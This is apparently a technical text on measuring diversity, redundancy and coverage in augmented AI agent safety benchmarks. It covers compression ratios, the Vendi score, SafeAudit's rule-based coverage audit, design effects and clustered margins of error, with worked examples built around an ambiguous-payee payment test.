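| Instructions | "Pay the outstanding invoice from Harlow Supplies"; "Settle what we owe Denby Printing"; "Could you clear Marlow's bill today?"; "Send Okafor Ltd their money" | "Pay the outstanding invoice from Harlow Supplies", four times |
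| Environments | Two payees match, in all four | Two payees match; the account is closed; the sum is above the user's limit; the invoice is already paid |
| Different words / all words | 24/24 = 1.00 | 7/28 = 0.25 |
| Mistakes tested | 1 | 4 |

Set B is the better safety test, even though Set A gets the highest possible score and Set B gets the lowest possible for four copies of that sentence. A builder could include the environments' text in the count, but most of the words would then come from long emails and payee lists.

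The compression ratio measures repetition with a file-compression program such as gzip, which saves space by storing a short reference in place of a repeated passage:

$$\text{compression ratio} = \frac{\text{original size}}{\text{compressed size}}$$

A higher compression ratio means more repetition. The ratio takes very little computing, and on news summaries it agreed closely with most of the other word-based scores. But gzip detects repeats only within the previous 32 kilobytes of text, so it can miss two copies of an item that are far apart in the file. Readers also need to check whether a project reports the ratio or its inverse. *SPA* (2026), a method of rewriting texts to teach facts to language models, treats lower values as more repetitive.

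A variant of the ratio replaces each word with its part of speech before compressing. "Pay the outstanding invoice from Harlow Supplies" and "Settle the open bill from Harlow Supplies" both become verb, article, adjective, noun, preposition, name. This can reveal that a generator keeps using one sentence pattern, but it would also match "Cancel the second booking from Patel Travel", which is a different test.

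All these scores depend heavily on length, because longer texts reuse more words. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, full news articles scored 2.64 on n-gram diversity, while their first three sentences scored 3.04. Cutting every text to the same length makes the scores comparable. *SPA* drops texts of fewer than 100 words and cuts the rest to exactly 100. Cutting an agent test this way could easily remove the payee list.

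*SPA* also computes diversity separately for each source text. One of its measures, Self-BLEU, compares each rewriting with the others from the same source and averages the overlap in their wording. A builder could do the same for the tests expanded from each seed, then measure the diversity of the seeds separately. A single score for the whole set can't show whether the variety comes from different seeds or from different wordings of the same seed.

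### Average distance between items

Many projects compare meaning instead, using the embeddings that also serve to find near-duplicates. The usual score is the average distance over all pairs of items:

$$\bar d = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(1-\cos(\mathbf{a}_i,\mathbf{a}_j)\right)$$

This average can hide duplicates. If the Harlow item and a hotel item have nothing in common, a set with two copies of each has two pairs at distance 0 and four at distance 1, so its average is 0.67. A set of four different but moderately alike items, with a distance of 0.6 between every pair, averages 0.60, so it scores lower despite containing twice as many distinct tests. *Measuring Diversity* (2024), a mathematical study of such scores, shows that average distance can even reach its maximum on a set that contains duplicates.

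The average also changes little once a set has more than a few situations. If a large set covers $m$ unrelated situations, each with the same number of identical items, the average is about $1-1/m$. Going from ten situations to twenty raises it only from 0.90 to 0.95, which a reader could take for a trivial improvement.

### Entropy over categories

If each item has a category, such as its hazard or its setting, a builder can measure both how many categories the set contains and how evenly the items fill them. Shannon entropy combines the two. If a share $p_k$ of the items is in category $k$, the entropy is

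$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$$

Eight equally common categories have an entropy of 3 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy converts it back into a number of categories, here $2^3=8$. If the items are spread unevenly across the categories, the result is lower than the actual count. It is the number of equally common categories that would have the same entropy.

Seed2Harvest, a method for expanding safety tests of image generators, shows how much depends on the choice of category. In *From Seed to Harvest*, Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) started with 1,000 human-written prompts that look innocent but can lead to harmful or stereotyped pictures. They identified seven strategies in such prompts, such as vague wording, double meanings and changes of place, and had four language models write new versions of every seed with every strategy. For each seed and strategy, they grouped the 20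 candidates by their embeddings and kept four that were unlike each other. The models refused some requests, so the result was 27,650 prompts instead of 28,000.

The researchers measured diversity by the places that the prompts name. In the table, the last column converts their entropies into equally common places.

| Set | Prompts | Places named | Entropy | Equally common places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
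| Human seeds | 1,000 | 58 | 5.28 | 39 |
| Strategies without seeds | 1,050 | 130 | 5.99 | 64 |
| Seeds with strategies | 27,650 | 535 | 7.48 | 179 |

The number of places rose more than ninefold, but the number of equally common places rose less than fivefold, so many of the new places must appear rarely. The final set is also about 27 times as large as the seed set, and a larger set has more chances to mention a new place. Comparing random samples of 1,000 prompts from each set would separate the effect of the method from that of size.

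The expansion could not add new attack strategies, because the researchers took all seven from the human prompts and applied them to every seed by design. It did balance their use and carry some over to kinds of harm where the human prompts had rarely used them. An even split among seven strategies has an entropy of 2.81, and adding more prompts cannot raise it further. One of the seven strategies was to change the place, so much of the increase in places comes from the generators following their instructions.

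More places are useful here because an image generator may stereotype one country and not another. A builder would probably learn much less from moving the supplier in the Harlow item from Leeds to Lagos. Quaye and colleagues warn that if the seeds lack variety, the expansion may repeat or amplify their biases instead of finding new weaknesses. *Bridging the Scale Gap* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2026) later applied the method to three datasets and reported about 20 times as much geographic and demographic coverage on average. The term "coverage" makes sense if the reference is a list of the world's places and peoples, but the figure does not measure how many kinds of attack the prompts contain.

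### The Vendi score

Entropy needs categories, and someone has to choose them. The Vendi score, from Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, replaces them with a measure of similarity between items. The program puts the similarities into a table $K$ with one row and one column per item, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. It divides the table by the number of items $n$ and finds its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, numbers that describe how the items group together. They add up to 1, so they can take the place of the category shares in the entropy formula:

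$$\text{Vendi score}=\exp\left(-\sum_i\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\right)$$

For the two Harlow copies and two hotel copies, the table is

$$\frac{K}{4}=\frac14\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0, so the entropy is $\ln 2$ and the score is 2, which matches the two different items in the set. The four moderately similar items, which had the lower average distance, score 3.3. Going from ten unrelated situations to twenty would raise the score from 10 to 20.

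Duplicates can pull the Vendi score well below the number of different tests in a set. A set of fifty identical Harlow items and fifty unrelated ones contains 51 different tests, but its Vendi score is only about 14 because half the set is a single test. Deleting 49 of the Harlow copies would raise the score to 51 without adding any new tests. A builder who reports a large rise in the Vendi score should therefore say whether it came from new items or from deletions.

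The score also depends on how the builder measures similarity. The Harlow and Denby items, for instance, count as almost two tests when compared by wording but as one when compared by hazard and safe action. The score uses only the content of the items, so it doesn't measure how closely agents' results on them agree, and that agreement determines the precision of a safety score.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 embedding-based diversity measures in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They built series of datasets, each with 10,000 elements, and changed one thing at a time: the number of categories, how evenly the items filled them, or how different the categories were. They then scored each measure on how well it ranked the datasets in the right order, with 1 for a perfect match.

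On sentences from Wikipedia, Graph Entropy did best, averaging 0.88 over the three kinds of change. It links the texts in a network and measures the network's entropy. The Vendi score averaged 0.77. Average distance did about half as well on the sentences as on simulated data, and Su and colleagues recommend against using it. No measure responded to only one of the three changes, so a builder can't tell from a rise in measured diversity what has changed.

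The results also depended on the embedding model. With one model, average distance was poor at detecting the number of categories and how evenly the sentences were spread across them. With another, it detected evenness well but was still poor on the number. A model built to represent writing style could not detect differences in topic. Su and colleagues tested single sentences, so their ranking of the measures may not hold for whole agent tests, where one line in a payee list can determine which action is safe.

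### Agreement in the results

A builder can also ignore the text and compare how models perform. If every agent that passes one item passes another, and every agent that fails one fails the other, the second item seems unnecessary. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Evaluation*, measure this as a correlation. If $r_i$ is the list of all models' results on item $i$, the redundancy of items $i$ and $j$ is

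$$R(i,j)=\rho(r_i,r_j)$$

Here $\rho$ is an ordinary correlation coefficient between two items. Their program drops an item if its text or its results are too similar to those of an earlier item, then searches for a small subset that predicts each model's score on the full benchmark. On HellaSwag, a common-sense test of about 10,000 questions, they report that 400 questions kept every model within 5% of its original ranking.

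A small subset can predict full scores even if the other 9,600 questions aren't copies. Even random subsets do fairly well. With 50 HellaSwag questions, the selected subset predicted full scores with a typical error of 2.26 points, compared with 2.57 for a random one. With 500, the errors were 0.51 and 0.83. A sample can estimate an overall result closely even when the items differ, as when a poll of a thousand voters comes close to an election result.

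Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks*, measured redundancy in 18 benchmarks for models that handle images and text. They ranked the models on random subsets of the questions, drawing each subset 100 times, and compared these rankings with the full ranking. Half the questions or fewer were usually enough for the rankings to correlate at 0.95, but predicting the models' actual scores to a similar standard took over 90% of the questions. For safety, the actual score often matters more, because a company needs to know how often its agent sends money to the wrong place, as well as whether a rival's agent does so more often.

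Their results also show why agreement between rankings doesn't prove that two items test the same thing. Rankings of the 50 weakest models were much more similar across skills than rankings of the 50 strongest. Both groups answered the same questions, so the extra agreement must have come from the models. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues suggest that weak models tend to improve at everything together.

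The same can happen with safety. Imagine ten agents, only five of which usually check before acting. Those five pass both the Harlow item and an item about deleting a shared folder, and the others fail both. Results on the two items correlate perfectly, although the items test different hazards. If a developer then trains an agent only to check payee lists, it will pass the Harlow item but may still delete the folder. A test builder who had dropped the folder item as redundant would miss that failure.

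Low agreement can also mislead, by making duplicate items look different. If each agent passes the Harlow item half the time by chance, two exact copies of it will give uncorrelated results. If every agent passes an item, its correlation with other items is undefined because its results don't vary.

Minimal pairs cause another problem. An agent that always pays will pass the one-payee item and fail the two-payee item, while an agent that never pays will do the opposite. The results on the two items therefore have a correlation of −1 across such agents. Wang, Wang and colleagues ignore the sign when they average an item's redundancy over the benchmark, so this pair would count as completely redundant in that average. Their filter, however, uses the sign and would keep both items if the texts differed enough.

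Agreement in results is most useful for deciding which items to run when a full run costs too much. A builder still has to compare what two items ask the agent to do to decide whether they test the same hazard.

### Counting categories

The most common evidence of coverage is a count of risk categories. Agent-SafetyBench sets a quota of 250 items for each of its eight categories, so the entropy of its category distribution is 3 bits, the highest possible. Both the count and the entropy would stay the same even if all 250 items in one category described the same accident.

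Counting benchmarks has the same weakness as counting items. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) sorts 40 agent safety benchmarks by the risks they cover. One category has nine benchmarks, but all nine give the agent a restricted set of tools in an isolated environment, and only two score safety and usefulness together. The paper calls this category "methodologically narrower than the count suggests".

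Seven of the benchmarks touch on robustness, meaning whether an agent's good behaviour holds up under small changes and errors. But according to the taxonomy, none is designed mainly to test whether an agent behaves the same way when a request is reworded without changing its meaning. A family of reworded items tests this. Many builders who augment their seeds may already have suitable items, but they would need to report results by family.

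Finer categories help only if they come from outside the set. If the builder derives them from the finished items, every category will contain at least one item, so coverage will always be 100%.

### How SafeAudit measures coverage

In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen and colleagues take another approach, called SafeAudit, which groups unsafe behaviour by what would prevent it. They turn a benchmark into a short list of safety rules, give an agent the rules and look for new cases in which it still does something unsafe. The method has five steps:

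1. A language model reads each case in the benchmark and writes a specific rule that would prevent the failure. For the Harlow item, the rule might be "MUST ask the user when more than one payee matches the supplier". General rules, such as one to verify all data, did not work.
2. A program picks the rule that makes the most cases safe, then the rule that fixes the most of what remains, and so on. People remove rules that repeat each other. The Email environment of Agent-SafetyBench came down to 12 rules.
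3. A generator writes new cases for the same tools.
4. The agent runs the new cases with a rule in its standing instructions. Any case with a safe result leaves the pool, and the agent runs the others with the next rule.
5. The cases that are still unsafe after the last rule count as uncovered. The uncovered rate is their share of all the new cases.

The approach avoids the weakness of text comparison because a good rule about duplicate payees prevents the mistake in both the Harlow and Denby items.

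The generator first writes 25 subcategories, each with a user's goal, a chain of tool calls and the step where something goes wrong. It then writes 20 cases for each subcategory, varying the user's job and how much the user leaves the agent to decide. One example in its prompt resembles the Harlow item. The user wants a financial report sent to "the billing head", but the address book lists two, one of them an outside contractor. The agent picks the first match and sends confidential figures outside the company.

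Chen and colleagues compared these 500 cases with 500 from each of two other generators. DirectGen prompts a model for failures without planning the tool calls first. SIRAJ starts from a fixed list of risk categories. The 36 comparisons cover twelve environments and three agents, and the table shows four of them.

| Benchmark and environment | Agent's model | DirectGen | SIRAJ | SafeAudit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
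| Agent-SafetyBench, Email | GPT-4o-mini | 31.8% | 40.0% | 56.4% |
| Agent-SafetyBench, Health | GPT-4o-mini | 20.2% | 21.8% | 69.6% |
| AgentHarm, Social media | GPT-4o-mini | 9.2% | 21.4% | 18.0% |
| ToolSafety, Utility | Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2% | 50.0% | 34.6% |

In Email, 282 of SafeAudit's 500 cases remained unsafe with all the rules applied. Chen and colleagues write that SafeAudit consistently has the highest uncovered rate, but SIRAJ has a higher rate in five of the 36 comparisons. Four of these gaps are at most 3.4 percentage points, and the fifth, in the last row, is over 15 points. None of the five is in Agent-SafetyBench, where SafeAudit's lead is largest.

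SafeAudit also concludes that existing benchmarks miss more than 20% of unsafe patterns. The average uncovered rate across its 36 comparisons is about 31%, but all twelve AgentHarm results are below 20%. With GPT-5 as the agent, the rate in five Agent-SafetyBench environments is 6.6% to 13.4%, including 9.8% in Email.

On 100 harmless tasks, GPT-4o-mini's success rate fell from 88% to 84% when it had all the rules, so the rules did not work simply by making agents refuse everything.

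#### What affects the uncovered rate

The GPT-5 results show that the rate depends on the agent as well as the benchmark. Chen and colleagues attribute the low figures to GPT-5's better safety training and its ability to apply a rule to new situations. An agent that would have acted safely without any rules also lowers the rate. But the range of hazards in Agent-SafetyBench doesn't change with the agent, so a single rate can't measure how complete the benchmark is. The rate is more useful for comparing two benchmarks with the same agent, generator and judge.

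SafeAudit's prompt tells its generator to write cases that resist simple rules. DirectGen's prompt doesn't, so part of SafeAudit's lead may come from targeting what the score measures. SafeAudit's prompt also calls for user requests that imply someone has already checked the details. If a user writes "I've confirmed this is the right Harlow account", reasonable people may disagree about whether the agent should ask again. Some uncovered cases could therefore reflect disagreement about the right answer rather than gaps in the benchmark.

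Chen and colleagues checked the judge by repeating four comparisons with GPT-4.1 as the judge. SafeAudit still had a higher rate than the baseline in all four, but its lead fell from 24.6 to 12.2 points in Email and from 30.6 to 13.6 points in a home-assistant environment. The lead seems real, but its size is uncertain.

The procedure can also lower the rate by chance, because a single safe verdict removes a case for good. The main judge is Agent-SafetyBench's trained grader, which is 91.5% accurate. If it wrongly passed 8.5% of unsafe runs, independently each time, only about a third of the truly uncovered cases would remain after 12 rules ($0.915^{12}\approx0.34$). A judge probably repeats its verdict on similar runs, so the real loss should be smaller. Still, each additional rule gives a case another chance to be removed, so a benchmark with more rules would look more complete for that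 reason alone.

When the researchers shuffled the order of the rules, the Email environment averaged 53.8% with a standard deviation of 5.2 points. In three other environments, the standard deviation was 6.4 to 8.8 points. The researchers call this variation low, but it is larger than many of the gaps between SafeAudit and the better baseline.

#### Counting cases or patterns

The uncovered rate counts cases, so repeats can raise it. Suppose 20 of 500 new cases are uncovered, a rate of 4%, and all 20 come from one subcategory. If the generator writes another 100 cases of the same kind, the rate rises to 120 out of 600, or 20%, although nobody has found a new hazard. Each Email subcategory has 20 cases, so the 282 uncovered ones could come from all 25 subcategories or from as few as 15.

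Chen and colleagues also tried between 20 and 35 subcategories, and the Email rate stayed between 50.8% and 58.0%. They take this as a sign that the method is robust. It also means a builder could add many more patterns and see little change in the rate.

Their test of larger budgets has the same limitation. In two environments, they measured the uncovered rate on the first 10 cases, then 20, and so on up to 100. The rate rose and then levelled off, which they interpret as approaching fuller coverage. But the rate can level off while the generator keeps finding new patterns. If the uncovered rate stays at 56%, 100 cases give 56 failures and 500 give 280. The curve is flat whether those failures involve three hazards or a hundred.

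A builder can check whether the generator is running out of patterns by counting the different patterns among the uncovered cases, especially those that have appeared only once. If $f_1$ patterns have appeared exactly once in $n$ random cases, a standard estimate of the chance that the next case has a new pattern is $f_1/n$. For example, six such patterns in 100 cases give an estimate of 6%.

Chen and colleagues provide a way to label patterns, as a triple with three parts:

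- The mechanism is how the fault arises. There are five: ambiguity, outdated information, missing information, using the wrong field or record, and trusting unchecked input.
- The position is where it happens: when the agent retrieves information, turns it into a tool's arguments, chooses an action or checks the result.
- The scenario is the kind of detail that separates the right option from the wrong one, such as a person's role or a date.

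For the Harlow item, the triple might be ambiguity, choosing an action, and account number. The Denby item and the thousand payment requests with duplicate payees would all have the same triple, so they would count as one pattern. A model labels the cases and treats a new case as novel if the benchmark has no matching triple.

In most environments, more than half of SafeAudit's uncovered cases were novel by this definition. In one case, the agent replies to the right invoice email but takes the payment link from a different, forwarded conversation. A builder could turn this case into a new seed.

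In ToolSafety's environments, only about 40% to 55% of the uncovered cases were novel for each of the three generators. The benchmark already contained the patterns in the rest, but the agent didn't apply its rules to the new cases. The uncovered rate therefore overstates how much the benchmark leaves out. One way to estimate this effect would be to write the rules from half of the benchmark and test them on the other half. Any failures on patterns common to both halves would come from the rules rather than from gaps in coverage.

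The published novelty score still counts cases, so twenty cases with the same new triple count twenty times. Counting distinct triples would avoid this, but the result would depend on how the cases are labeled. The five mechanisms and four positions make only 20 combinations, which a modest test set could cover, so most of the differences between triples come from the free-text scenario. Scenarios, like the signatures for near-duplicates, need a fixed vocabulary before a program can count them.

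The scheme also fits hazards like those in AgentHarm less well, because the user asks for something harmful and no lookup or payee list has to go wrong. SafeAudit mostly writes requests from honest or careless users. About 85% of its cases for AgentHarm's drugs environment were novel, but this may partly reflect the difference between harmful requests and honest mistakes. A builder could add a mechanism for harmful requests and then list the number of families, items and failures for each triple. A thousand variants of the Harlow mistake would then take up one row, and someone could check the other rows against the company's log of mistaken payments.

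## How many independent tests an augmented set is worth

If an agent fails 40 of 400 items, its failure rate is 10%, and the usual formula gives a 95% margin of error of ±2.9 percentage points. The formula assumes that the 400 results are independent, but they probably aren't if the items come from 40 seeds, with a family of ten items for each seed. An agent that overlooks the second Harlow payee in one variant, for example, will probably overlook it in others. The true margin is then wider, and it grows as results within a family agree more strongly.

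### The design effect

The within-family correlation, ρ, measures this agreement. It is 0 if two items from the same family agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. Suppose the agent fails a share $p$ of all items and has just failed one item in a family. The chance that it also fails another item from that family is

$$p+\rho(1-p)$$

With a 10% failure rate and a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 between items in the same family, an item has a 55% chance of failing if another item in its family has failed. The chance is still 10% if the failed item is from a different family.

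The correction follows from adding up variances. Take $S$ families of $m$ items each, where every result has variance $\sigma^2$ (for a pass or fail, $p(1-p)$). Two results from the same family have covariance $\rho\sigma^2$, and results from different families have none. A family's average combines $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances, so its variance is

$$\frac{m\sigma^2+m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{m^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left[1+(m-1)\rho\right]$$

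Averaging over $S$ independent families divides this by $S$. With $Sm$ independent items, the variance would be just $\sigma^2/(Sm)$, so the part in brackets is the factor by which the families inflate it. Statisticians call this the design effect, $D$, and dividing the number of items by it gives the effective number of items:

$$D=1+(m-1)\rho\qquad\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{Sm}{D}$$

For 40 families of ten with a ρ of 0.5, $D$ is $1+9\times0.5=5.5$. The 400 items are therefore worth about 73 independent ones, and the margin is

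$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.1\times0.9}{73}}\approx 6.9\text{ points}$$

The builder can say only that the agent fails between 3% and 17% of the time, a much wider range than the 7% to 13% the usual formula gives.

### Why more variants soon stop helping

As the families grow, the effective number of tests approaches a ceiling of $S/\rho$, which is 80 for 40 seeds and a ρ of 0.5.

| Set | Items | Design effect | Effective number | 95% margin |
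|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 families of 10 | 400 | 5.5 | 73 | ±6.9 points |
| 40 families of 20 | 800 | 10.5 | 76 | ±6.7 points |
| 40 families of 100 | 4,000 | 50.5 | 79 | ±6.6 points |
| 80 families of 10 | 800 | 5.5 | 145 | ±4.9 points |

Doubling the variants adds the equivalent of about three and a half items, while doubling the seeds adds 73. A builder can also turn the formula round to find the family size needed for a target effective number $n_0$:

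$$m=\frac{n_0(1-\rho)}{S-n_0\rho}$$

The builder needs seven items in each of the 40 families to make the set worth 70 independent items, 15 in each to make it worth 75, and 79 in each to make it worth 79. No number of variants will make it worth 80. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives the same limit for a single group of related human judgments.

In a crossed set such as InjecAgent, each list limits how many independent items the set can be worth. For pass-or-fail results, the square of Cramér's V is the share of the variation associated with a list, so the values of 0.28 and 0.31 for InjecAgent's user tasks correspond to correlations of roughly 0.08 and 0.10. With 17 user tasks, the benchmark could never be worth more than about 180 to 220 independent items, however many planted instructions the researchers added.

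The same formula applies to repeated runs of one item, with the item as the family. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, ran 225 short scenarios 30 times each. At temperature 0 the answers hardly varied between runs, so treating the 6,750 runs as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. This factor is almost exactly $\sqrt{30}$, so the 29 extra runs of each scenario added almost no information.

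Having a model grade the same trajectory several times may also add little. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven models each judge ten times whether an answer agreed with a reference answer. On a balanced set of answers, the correlation between repeated verdicts was 0.50 to 0.93, depending on the model and prompt. Ten verdicts were therefore worth 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

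### Estimating the correlation

A builder can estimate ρ from the results by comparing how much the family averages differ with how much results vary inside families. For families of equal size, where $\bar x_s$ is the failure rate in family $s$ and $\bar x$ is the overall rate, the two quantities are

$$B=\frac{m\sum_s(\bar x_s-\bar x)^2}{S-1}\qquad\qquad W=\frac{m\sum_s \bar x_s(1-\bar x_s)}{S(m-1)}$$

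and the estimate is

$$\hat\rho=\frac{B-W}{B+(m-1)W}$$

The table applies this to three ways an agent could fail 40 of the 400 items.

| Where the 40 failures fall | Estimated ρ | Effective number | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in each of 40 families | −0.11, treated as 0 | 400 | ±2.9 points |
| Five in each of 8 families | 0.39 | 89 | ±6.2 points |
| All ten in each of 4 families | 1 | 40 | ±9.3 points |

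All three agents have the same 10% failure rate, so a reader needs the family labels to tell their results apart. Removing duplicates is a cruder correction. When Jin and colleagues reduced 200 queries to 162, for example, they in effect treated every pair of near-duplicates as having a correlation of 1 and every other pair as having a correlation of 0.

Published correlations (ρ) within families vary widely. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured them for GSM-Symbolic, which makes many versions of school maths problems from templates, and for SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 coding tasks from 12 software repositories. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compared ordinary standard errors with ones that account for families. On MGSM, which translates each maths problem into several languages, the corrected standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one.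 With ten versions of each problem, this implies a ρ of about 0.28.

De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *DiagnosticIQ*, generated 6,690 multiple-choice questions from 118 rules for maintaining industrial equipment. They analysed 5,180 of these and reported a mean ρ of 0.896. At that ρ, the 5,180 questions are worth only about 130 independent ones. Their other results suggest a lower correlation. Margins of error calculated from each rule's average were 3.2 times as wide as those that treat the questions as independent, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.22 and an effective number of about 500. Models got all of a rule's questions right or all of them wrong in only 7.3% of cases, but this would be common if ρ were near 0.9. The reported 0.896 may describe the reliability of a rule's average rather than the agreement between two single questions.

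| Benchmark | What the items in a family share | ρ | What ten items from one family are worth | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic | A problem template | 0.74 | 1.3 | Qiu |
| MGSM | A maths problem | about 0.28 | 2.8 | Miller |
| DiagnosticIQ | A maintenance rule | about 0.22 | 3.4 | De Silva and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Verified | A software repository | 0.037 | 7.5 | Qiu |

None of these benchmarks tests safety. Reworded variants of one agent test are probably more like versions of a maths template than like different tasks from one repository, so 0.5 is a plausible guess for them. A builder should replace this guess with an estimate.

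Even a tiny correlation can matter when families are huge. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge with about 859 questions in each of 14 subjects. For differences between closely ranked models, the median correlation within a subject was only 0.001. This gives a design effect of about 1.9, so the benchmark's 12,032 questions are worth a little over half as many independent questions.

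#### Using a pilot

A builder can estimate ρ from a pilot before writing the full set. Qiu recommends several items from each of at least 15 seeds. With pilots of 15 to 24 maths questions, most predictions of how much the family structure would widen the spread of scores were within about 16% of the actual value. With six questions, some were more than a third too low. Checking the prediction properly requires data that shares no seeds with the pilot. In Qiu's first analysis, the checking data included harder versions of many pilot questions.

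Each estimate of ρ applies to one agent on one benchmark. Across 129 systems tested on SWE-bench Verified, ρ mostly lay between 0.007 and 0.073. A builder can plan with the typical value from earlier agents, then re-estimate ρ from the new agent's results.

The family labels also have to reflect what could have varied between samples of tests. Qiu grouped problems from MATH-500 by subject and difficulty, and the formula predicted the spread of scores fairly well when each sample drew on different groups. But most of that spread disappeared when every sample had the same mix of groups. If an agent benchmark has a fixed quota of payment, booking and file-sharing tests, the builder should therefore estimate ρ for seeds within each category rather than for the categories themselves.

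### Margins that allow for families

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which need no separate estimate of ρ. For each family, the program adds up how far its results lie above or below the overall average, then squares the total. If $x_{is}$ is the result on item $i$ of family $s$ and $n$ is the number of items, the standard error is

$$\text{SE}=\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_s\left(\sum_i(x_{is}-\bar x)\right)^2}$$

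The error grows when the results in a family all fall on the same side of the average, because their deviations add up. Deviations in opposite directions largely cancel out. For the agent that fails five items in each of eight families, the formula gives an error of 3.2 points, which produces the same ±6.2 margin as in the table of failure patterns.

Another method, the family bootstrap, draws whole families at random, with replacement, until it has as many families as the original set has. It computes the score, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. Drawing single items instead would repeat the mistake of treating items from the same family as independent.

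Both methods estimate how much families vary using only the families in the set, so they become unreliable when the set has few families. Qiu tested this with a small maths model on GSM-Symbolic by drawing 1,000 samples of 100 problems and checking how often each 95% interval contained the model's true score.

| Templates × problems from each | Spread of scores (standard deviation) | Ordinary interval contains the true score | Family bootstrap contains it |
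|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

With ten templates, the ordinary interval missed the true score about half the time. The bootstrap interval was much better but still missed it three times as often as it should have. When all the coding tasks came from one repository, the bootstrap interval never contained the true score, because there was only one family to draw. Qiu got better results by multiplying the ordinary margin by $\sqrt{D}$, using a value of ρ estimated in a pilot on other seeds. Those intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time on the maths sets with several problems per template.

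A hierarchical model is another option for small sets. It gives each family its own failure rate, treats those rates as draws from a common distribution, and estimates that distribution's average and spread. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) compared such a model with ordinary and clustered intervals on simulated data. Only the hierarchical model gave accurate intervals at every sample size. The comparison favours it somewhat, because the researchers generated the data from the same kind of model. With few families, the result also depends more on what the builder assumes about the spread before seeing any data.

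These methods need family labels, which older benchmarks often lack. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) inferred the families from embeddings and used a hierarchical model to estimate how many there were. On four sets of attack prompts, counting every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. On one set, the correction cut the gap between two small models' attack success rates from ten percentage points to two.

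However, several of the corrected intervals were narrower than the ordinary ones. For one model on that set, the interval shrank from 22–40% to 24–28%. The method averages over the groups it finds, and seems to leave out the uncertainty about groups missing from the set. It also assumes that all prompts in a group have the same success rate, which would be a bad assumption if the embeddings had put a minimal pair in the same group.

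When two agents take the same items, Miller recommends computing the difference on each item and applying the clustered formula to the differences. If both agents do badly on the same families, much of the variation cancels out. De Silva and colleagues compared their top two models this way. Treating all 5,180 questions as independent gave a p-value of 0.15, and comparing averages for each rule gave 0.51. Neither is good evidence of a difference, but a developer who saw the first might collect a few more variants in the hope of a significant result.

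### Weighting by item or by family

Differences in family size can change the average failure rate as well as its margin of error. Suppose nine families have one item each and a tenth has eleven. The agent passes the nine single items and fails all eleven in the tenth family. The failure rate is 11 out of 20, or 55%, if every item counts equally, and 1 out of 10, or 10%, if every family does. As with the fifty Harlow variants earlier, the better figure depends on how often the agent meets each situation in its real work.

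Builders rarely choose family sizes to match real use. A family may be large because the generator could easily extend it, or because the validity checks rejected fewer of its variants. Weighting by family is therefore a better default than weighting by item. If there is a record of how often each situation arises, those frequencies are better weights.

The choice of weighting made little difference in DiagnosticIQ. The leading model scored 77.4% by question and 75.9% by rule, and it stayed first under all four weightings that De Silva and colleagues tried. Giving each type of equipment equal weight swapped second and third place.

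With unequal families, the ordinary average family size also gives too small a design effect. For an average over items, the right size to use is

$$m'=\frac{\sum_s m_s^2}{\sum_s m_s}$$

where $m_s$ is the number of items in family $s$. Take the earlier set of fifty Harlow variants and fifty unrelated items. The average family has about two items, but $m'$ is 25.5, because half the items belong to a family of fifty. With a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 13.25, and the hundred items are worth fewer than eight independent ones. Giving each of the 51 families equal weight raises the effective number to about 51, since the Harlow variants no longer make up half the average.

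### When the agent fails nothing

A safety test often ends with no failures at all, and the usual formula then gives a margin of zero. Bowyer and colleagues point out that this wrongly suggests certainty. A better summary is an upper bound, the highest failure rate that would still have at least a 5% chance of producing a clean result. For $n$ independent items it is

$$1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If all 400 items are independent, the bound is 0.7%. If each family counts as one item, $n$ is 40 and the bound is 7.2%, about ten times as high.

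For a correlation in between, it is tempting to put the effective number of 73 into the formula, which gives 4.0%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns against this, because the effective number describes the variance of an average and is not a count of real trials. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each family's failure rate comes from a beta distribution. When ρ is 0.5, the chance that 40 families of ten contain no failures is

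$$\left[\prod_{j=1}^{10}\left(1-\frac pj\right)\right]^{40}$$

This equals 5% when $p$ is about 2.5%. The shortcut was too pessimistic here, because ten passes in a row give more evidence about a family than one pass does, even when the items are closely related.

If the agent passes every test, though, every family has the same average, so the results can't be used to estimate ρ and choose a bound. The builder has to either estimate ρ from the results of an earlier agent that failed some tests or publish the 7.2% bound, which is valid for any correlation within families as long as the families are independent of each other.

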